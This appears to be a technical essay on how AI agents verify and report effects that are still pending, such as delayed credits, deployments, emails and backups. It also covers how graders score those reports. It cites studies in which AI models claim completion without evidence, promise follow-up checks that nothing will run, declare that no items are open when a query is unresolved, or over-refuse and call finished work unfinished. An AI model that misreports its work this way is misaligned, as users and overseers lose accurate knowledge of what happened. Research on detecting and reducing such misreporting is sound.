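Suppose a user asks an agent to add a $50 credit to a customer's record, which shows a balance of $20. The service applies the credit after one second, but the reply gets lost and the tool times out at 10 seconds. The agent reads the balance from a copy that runs 40 seconds behind. The service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and the agent may retry once.

| Time since the request | Two-valued check | Three-valued check |
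|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The copy shows $20, so the answer is "false" and the agent sends the credit again | The copy shows $20, so the answer is "unknown" and the agent waits |
| 20 seconds | The copy still shows $20, so the agent reports failure | The copy still shows $20, so the agent keeps waiting |
| 60 seconds | The balance is $120, but the session is over | The copy shows $70, so the agent reports success |

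The first agent tells the user that the credit failed after giving the customer $100. An idempotency key would have prevented the duplicate credit and kept the balance at $70. The agent would still have read $20 at 20 seconds and reported failure, so the user also needs the third answer.

An agent that waits for an effect needs a rule for when to stop reporting it as unknown and conclude that the request failed. If requests take effect within 30 seconds or not at all, and the copy it reads is never more than 60 seconds behind, a credit still missing from the balance after 90 seconds means the request failed. Real limits can be much longer. Stripe's *Search customers* says that new data is normally searchable in under a minute but can take up to an hour during outages.

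An agent can avoid the wait by using a read that includes every write completed before the request. Chargebee's *Read consistency* explains that retrieving a single customer from this billing service works this way, whereas lists and filtered searches may show an earlier state. With a read like this, the agent would have seen $70 at 12 seconds, but it would still miss a credit that the service had not yet applied.

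### Checking until a deadline

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested checks that run over a period of time on a live data service with several independently run storage sites. In one task, an agent had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. A separate program read the file's size at that site every 3 seconds and compared it with the expected size. The agent could not see these checks or change the condition they tested.

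The program returned "Fulfilled" if its readings showed the right size by the deadline, "Violated" if they did not, and "NotDetermined" if it lacked enough readable evidence. Even without an added fault, 23 of 56 runs missed the deadline. Some models gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health status stayed green, but the file did not arrive.

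In other runs, the agent's completion report was withheld until the program detected the required state. Later observations were consistent with the reports it released. When the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer, tasks that remained unresolved ended as "unverified".

"Violated" means that the effect did not become visible by the deadline. A file that arrives after 36 seconds has missed a 30-second deadline, but an agent that reported at 30 seconds that the copy had failed permanently would be wrong.

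### Matching the evidence to the request

A postcondition can be true because of something other than the agent's request. If the agent checks only that the customer's balance is $70, an unrelated payment of $50 would make the check pass. If the customer spends $10 just after the credit arrives, the balance is $60 and the check fails even though the credit worked. The agent can avoid both errors by using the request's identifier to look up the credit.

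| Request | Check that is too weak | Check that matches the request |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a fix | The site loads | The running service reports the commit that contains the fix |
| Send a contract | An email to the supplier exists | A delivery record carries the message ID from this request |
| Record an invoice | The invoice row exists | The row has the right invoice number and amount |
| Add a credit | The balance has changed | Exactly one credit carries this request's identifier |

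Comparing commits would have caught the error in case r4587. Kubernetes generation numbers allow the same comparison, and a condition that is True for an older generation should count as "unknown" for the new request.

A postcondition can easily omit a requirement. In Mansoor and colleagues' own customer task, the agent had to send exactly one welcome message, but the formal postcondition covers only the account's status and activation time, so an agent that sent two messages would still satisfy it. This may explain how the wrapper reached 100% success at the high fault level while 20% of its runs contained duplicates.

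Standard tools often include checks for existence. AWS's *instance-exists* documents a command that waits until a virtual server appears in a list. The command can succeed before the server is ready to use.

Failing to find something can also mislead an agent. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that a "not found" error after a request to terminate a server does not mean that the server has stopped or will stop. An agent that took this error as confirmation could leave a user paying for a running server. To check that a file had been deleted, Orzechowski and colleagues recorded its internal identifier before deleting it, then checked that its path was gone and that no site still held any of its data.

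Some systems make a model cite its evidence. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a model that answers "SUPPORTED" must cite specific entries in the record of the tool call, and the software treats an invalid answer as "UNKNOWN". This prevents the model from citing a result that isn't there. But the record covers the call itself, so if it contains only "queued", the agent needs to check again to learn what happened next.

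### What a check costs

A more reliable read can cost more. DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, charges one read unit for a strongly consistent read of an item up to 4 KB, and half a unit for a read that may be out of date. Services also limit how often clients can check. The customer database HubSpot allows five searches per second per account, so 25 agents each searching every five seconds would use the whole allowance.

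Waiting for an effect to become visible can take far longer than checking for it. In Limbo, Li varied the delay before a timed-out request took effect from 40 seconds to two hours. When the wrapper waited up to an hour before checking, 84% of runs produced every effect exactly once, but the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted idempotency keys and the harness attached them, the share was 94% and the average run took 1.5 minutes. The keys made it safe to repeat a request without first learning what had happened to it.

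Developers also have to write the verifiers. Software can't infer from a call to a messaging tool that the user wanted exactly one message, so someone has to state conditions like this for each kind of task.

### When no check is possible

Sometimes an agent cannot check an effect before its session ends. The service may offer no way to read the result, the copy of the data that the agent reads may stay out of date until after the session, or the effect may be scheduled for later, as with tonight's backup. Another session can check delayed effects, but if the service offers no way to read the result, the agent needs outside help.

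One of Limbo's services publishes posts but can't list them. When a request to such a service failed and it was unclear whether it had taken effect, frontier models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of cases and created duplicates in 13%. When they could read the state back, they usually did so and trusted the result, and the duplicate rate for writes without key protection rose to 28–31%. The comparison is biased toward asking for help, because the simulated operator could see what had happened. A real colleague might not be able to see any more than the agent, and the outcome would still be unknown.

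## What should a report say while an effect is still pending?

An agent that can't confirm an effect before its session ends still has to report to the user. An accurate interim report covers seven points. Suppose an agent has started a job that imports a customer list into a new database.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Action taken | I started importing the customer list. |
| Last status and its time | At 14:05 the import was still running. |
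| Job handle | The job ID is 4817. |
| What counts as success | All 12,000 customers should appear in the new database. |
| When it should settle | It should finish by 14:30. |
| Who or what will check | A scheduled check will send you the result at 14:35. |
| What to do if it fails | If it fails, keep using the old database. |

The time of the last status matters because the user may read the report an hour later. The success condition lets the user, or an agent in a later session, check the effect without guessing what the first agent counted as success. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that a coding agent's claim of completion name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. They have not tested whether such reports change what readers decide.

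Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient leaves before care is finished. *Hospital discharge documentation of a designated clinician for follow-up care* studied stroke and hip fracture patients who moved to other care facilities. For nearly 20% of them, the discharge summary named nobody responsible for follow-up, and these patients were 60% more likely to return to hospital or die within 30 days. The missing name may be a sign of poor care rather than a cause of harm, but including one takes little effort.

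### Who should fill in the status

A template doesn't help much if the model fills it in wrongly. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 synthetic logs in which a tool had accepted a query but never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on those results and add a record that listed open items or declared that there were none. In two runs, 71 and 70 of the 100 records declared that nothing was open.

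When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs that had passed the structural checks, so it could recognize the gap. A harness could therefore prompt the agent with that question before it writes its report. More reliably, the harness could fill in the status itself, since software can easily find a call that has no final result. Wang and colleagues found that while an action was available or pending, models were worse at following instructions to report progress, partly because they left the report out.

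### Three reports rewritten

The accurate reports below are only four or five words longer than the misleading ones.

| Effect | Misleading report | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | I fixed the checkout bug and pushed the change. The new version is deployed and production is healthy, so customers can place orders again. You can tell the support team that the problem is solved. | I pushed the checkout fix (commit 7c41e). At 14:05, production was still running the old version. Build 318 should go live by 14:20, and a scheduled check will then message you. Until it confirms the fix, treat checkout as broken. |
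| Email | I've emailed the contract to Harlow Supplies and they have received it. They can sign it today, so the agreement should be in place by tomorrow and you don't need to follow up. | Harlow Supplies' mail server accepted the contract at 10:02 (message ID ending 4f7). It could still bounce or land in spam, and I can't see the return mailbox. If they haven't replied by Thursday, please call them. |
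| Nightly task | Your database is now backed up every night at 3 a.m. I tested the backup and it works, so your data is protected from now on and you don't need to do anything else. | I scheduled a backup for 3 a.m. New York time every night (job db-backup). A manual test worked, but the schedule hasn't run yet. A monitor will email you any morning there's no new backup file by 4 a.m. |

An agent can make room to describe a pending effect by cutting reassurance from its report. "You don't need to follow up" is the most harmful sentence in the misleading email report, because it discourages the only person who could discover a failure from checking. The accurate version asks the user to check, because the agent can't.

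The report on the nightly task describes a check that repeats every morning, and the deadline for that check has to allow for normal delays. Anthropic says recurring tasks in a Claude Code session can start up to 30 minutes late, so a monitor that checked for the backup at 3:15 could raise a false alarm. These tasks also delete themselves after seven days, so an agent that used one for the backup would have to report the end date or choose a more permanent scheduler.

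### Holding the session open or reporting at once

An agent can keep its session open until the job reaches a terminal state. The user then gets a single message with the outcome, so nobody can mistake an interim report for a final one. If the job fails, the agent still has access to the conversation and files, and can often fix the problem before it reports. Nothing else has to start up later to report the outcome. Waiting can also use few resources, as SentinelBench showed with `wait_for`.

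Alternatively, the agent can report at once that the effect is pending and arrange a follow-up. For some effects this is the only realistic choice, since an email can bounce after five days and a nightly backup recurs indefinitely. An immediate report also tells the user what the agent has done, so if it deployed the wrong branch, the user may still be able to stop the deployment. A session kept open to wait for the effect can crash or run out of money before it reports anything. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), where tasks last several simulated weeks, a run ends when the agent has spent its budget.

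Doctors face the same choice when a patient is well enough to leave but a test result is pending. Bechir and Bechir (2025), in *Ready to Go, But Not Alone*, argue that keeping the patient in the hospital "just in case" is rarely the best solution if a named person tracks pending results every day. Their paper is a narrative review, which is fairly weak evidence, and it assumes the tracking works.

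*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 20–61% of test results for discharged patients received no follow-up. It also describes a child whose discharging team didn't know a urine culture was pending. The culture showed an infection, nobody acted on it, and the child returned several days later needing intensive care. In the paper's survey at one children's hospital, only 3 of 25 hospital physicians found it always or often clear who was responsible for such results.

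Suppose a job fails 5% of the time and its follow-up independently goes missing 20% of the time. Then 1 job in 100 fails without anyone telling the user. If 61% of follow-ups went missing, the figure would be about 3 in 100.

| | Hold the session open | Report at once and follow up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The user hears nothing until the job ends | The user hears about the action now and the outcome later |
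| Cost | An open session, and perhaps model calls, for the whole wait | A saved record and a later check or callback |
| Risk that nobody follows up | Low, unless the session ends early | Depends on whether the follow-up runs and who receives it |
| Undoing the action | The chance to cancel may pass before the user learns of a mistake | The user can cancel sooner |

It also matters whether the user can undo their next step. If they plan to delete an old database after a migration, they could misread an interim report and lose the data, so it is safer for the agent to hold the session open until the migration finishes. Waiting protects very little when the agent's own action is the irreversible part, as with sending an email.

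For a job that takes a few minutes, holding the session open is usually better, because the agent can repair a failure and the user barely waits. For anything that might outlast the session, the agent should report at once that the effect is pending. Some harnesses let the agent send a short pending notice and then keep watching.

### A promise to check later needs something that will run

An agent that has sent its final report can keep a promise such as "I'll check again in ten minutes" only if something restarts the agent. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use that term for promises that nothing in an agent's tools or runtime can carry out. They tested five models on 293 requests, such as a request to be told when an automated test run finishes.

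Four small open models, given no tools and no information about their runtime, failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something impossible or by claiming an action they had not taken. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked. The automated checker flagged some acceptable replies, but the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time even if we count every disputed case as acceptable.

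A scheduler reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can promise a check and never schedule it. The small models did this with 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for details. The researchers counted any call to a suitable tool as keeping the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

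*Empty Commitments* compares three remedies for the small models. The figures below are changes in percentage points when a scheduler was available.

| Remedy | Failures | Refusals of requests the agent could have served |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what its runtime can do | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to schedule the action or decline | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check the reply and have the model rewrite it if it fails | −12.5 | +0.8 |

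Rewriting worked best, but it removes the promise to check without scheduling the check, so the user gets an accurate message but no follow-up. A harness could instead schedule the missing check itself, or hold back the report until the agent schedules it.

An agent that promises a later check also needs a mechanism that can run at that time. If the user's laptop will be off at 3 a.m., only a Claude Code cloud task can run the check then, and it can't read files on that laptop. Anthropic's desktop tasks run without an open session but still need the computer on.

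Even an agent that keeps running may miss the right moment to check. *PM-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks to do at set times or events during a simulated week, while they are busy with other work, and finds that monitoring remains a bottleneck. It is therefore safer to set the time of a check in a scheduler than to rely on the model's own plans. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) describe a user who postpones a decision until after the weekend in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. A base model only replied, or offered a reminder without setting one, while their company's assistant scheduled its own check before the deadline.

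### Does this lead to constant hedging?

An agent rarely observes everything its report implies. If it qualified every detail it hadn't observed, users would have to search through the caveats for the one that mattered, and would soon stop reading them. Physicians have a similar problem with alerts. In Krishnasamy and colleagues' survey, all 11 hospital physicians who had missed a test result agreed that there were too many alerts to focus on the important ones, compared with 8 of the 14 others.

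Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how hedges affect readers. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces in response to a person's instructions, and asked whether they would accept each move. The figures below come from the groups that could not see the board.

| AI's message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
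|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Hedges helped when researchers who knew which moves were wrong chose where to put them. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the placement, people accepted fewer correct moves, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The description helped considerably even without a hedge. Naming the running commit in a deployment report could help in the same way.

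Pending effects are easier to report than puzzle pieces because the agent doesn't have to estimate its own confidence. Its records usually show that the final status is missing. It can say definitely that the push happened and that the build hasn't finished, and say nothing about details that are not in doubt. General instructions to be careful work less well, particularly because the newest models already tend to call finished work unfinished.

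A report's main claim can also be wrong despite a caveat. In Rocchia's experiment, adding "Be honest in your response" reduced the number of answers that ignored the missing query from 73 to 9 out of 100. But 83 of the new answers mentioned the problem and still answered from the old data. "Your site is live, though the build may still be running" has the same fault, since it leaves the pending status out of the main statement, where it belongs.

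#### When an inference is good enough

Caution can go too far, as it did in a false alarm from FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' automated detector. An agent claimed that installing a package had generated a file, and the annotators accepted the claim. `npm install` had succeeded in a folder that didn't previously contain the file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never looked for the file.

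The annotators' judgment seems right. The command had finished, it routinely produces that file, and no work remained on another machine. A successful push doesn't justify reporting "deployed", because the build comes afterwards and can still fail.

An agent can reasonably infer that an effect has happened when the step that produces it has ended and success at that step normally includes the effect. It should still check when a wrong inference would do serious harm. For example, before deleting something that only a newly written file can replace, the agent should make one more call to confirm that the file exists.

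### Truth and support are different

To assess an agent's claim fairly, a reviewer has to judge separately whether it was true when the agent made it and whether the agent's evidence supported it. If an agent says "done" without evidence and the effect completes an hour later, the agent still had no grounds for the claim. A claim can also be false even though the agent's evidence supported it, for example if a tool returned the wrong status.

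*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows that an answer can be correct without being supported. It covers 64 cases in which a model needed evidence before it answered. A controller looked for unsupported final claims, without knowing which were correct, and fetched the missing evidence for 21 of them. Ten of those answers had been wrong and became correct. The other eleven were lucky guesses that a test of accuracy alone would have passed, and they stayed the same but now had support. When an effect is pending, the extra evidence may show only that the job is still running, and then the agent has to change its claim.

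Some evaluations already distinguish whether an answer succeeds from whether its claims are supported. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a separate label for runs in which the answer succeeds but its claims lack support.

#### What FaithDetector can establish

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the records that precede it, picks out the claims it can check, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful. They compared FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

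| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over the faithful and unfaithful claims. The 12.64-point improvement has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The most useful gain is in recall. FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, compared with about two in five for the baseline. There is no separate score for pending effects.

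FaithDetector uses no information from after the report, so a lucky outcome can't affect its label. It can show that an agent had evidence only of a push when it wrote "deployed", but not whether the site was live at that moment or whether the deployment later failed. A "faithful" label means that the records support the claim, but the records may be wrong or incomplete.

Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), show that a log written only by the party under review can't prove that nothing is missing. They classify claims as supported, contradicted or undecidable. "Undecidable" is often the correct label for a claim that a pending effect has occurred, until someone obtains a record from the system that does the work.

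A detector that penalizes only false claims would reward an agent for leaving things out. Yang and colleagues propose giving evaluators three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one too hedged. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the faithful report should get full marks for reporting.

### Grading at the end of the session or after settlement

Suppose a build takes four minutes and succeeds, and three agents report on it after 30 seconds.

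| Report after 30 seconds | State of the site at 30 seconds | State of the site the next day | Agent's records at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The site is live." | Contradicts the report | Appears to confirm it | Don't support it |
| "The build has started, and the result is pending." | Consistent with the report | Makes the report look out of date | Support it |
| "I can't tell whether anything has started." | Doesn't contradict it | Doesn't contradict it | Show that it is too cautious |

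*ARE* (2025), the platform behind the Gaia2 benchmark, ends a turn when the agent reports to the user, and checks the agent's actions at that point. A grader that required the site to be live by then would catch the agent that falsely said it was, but would also fail the second agent, which started the right build and described it accurately.

Grading after the effect settles credits the second agent's work, but it also leaves the first agent's claim unpenalized. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control simulated devices, can grade either way. The interaction ends as soon as the agent signals that it has finished. The final check then uses the state at that moment or, if a fixed later time is set, the state after the simulation has run until then. If an agent turns on a heater and stops, the room may be cold at the immediate check but warm at the later one.

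A grader can avoid the choice by saving the history. It can then score the task on the state after settlement and use the state at the time of the report to check whether the claim was true. The agent's records up to that point show whether it had evidence for the claim. *SynthDCB* already logs state changes minute by minute, and *ReLiveGym* compares agents' timed commitments with what happened in the period they cover. In Maldaner and colleagues' SentinelBench, ending a task early cancels the events still on its schedule, so the grader would have to check the schedule to find out when they would have occurred.

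Late grading is easy in a simulator, which can skip ahead in time. On a live system, the grader has to wait as long as the user would, so a final score for an email might take most of a week.
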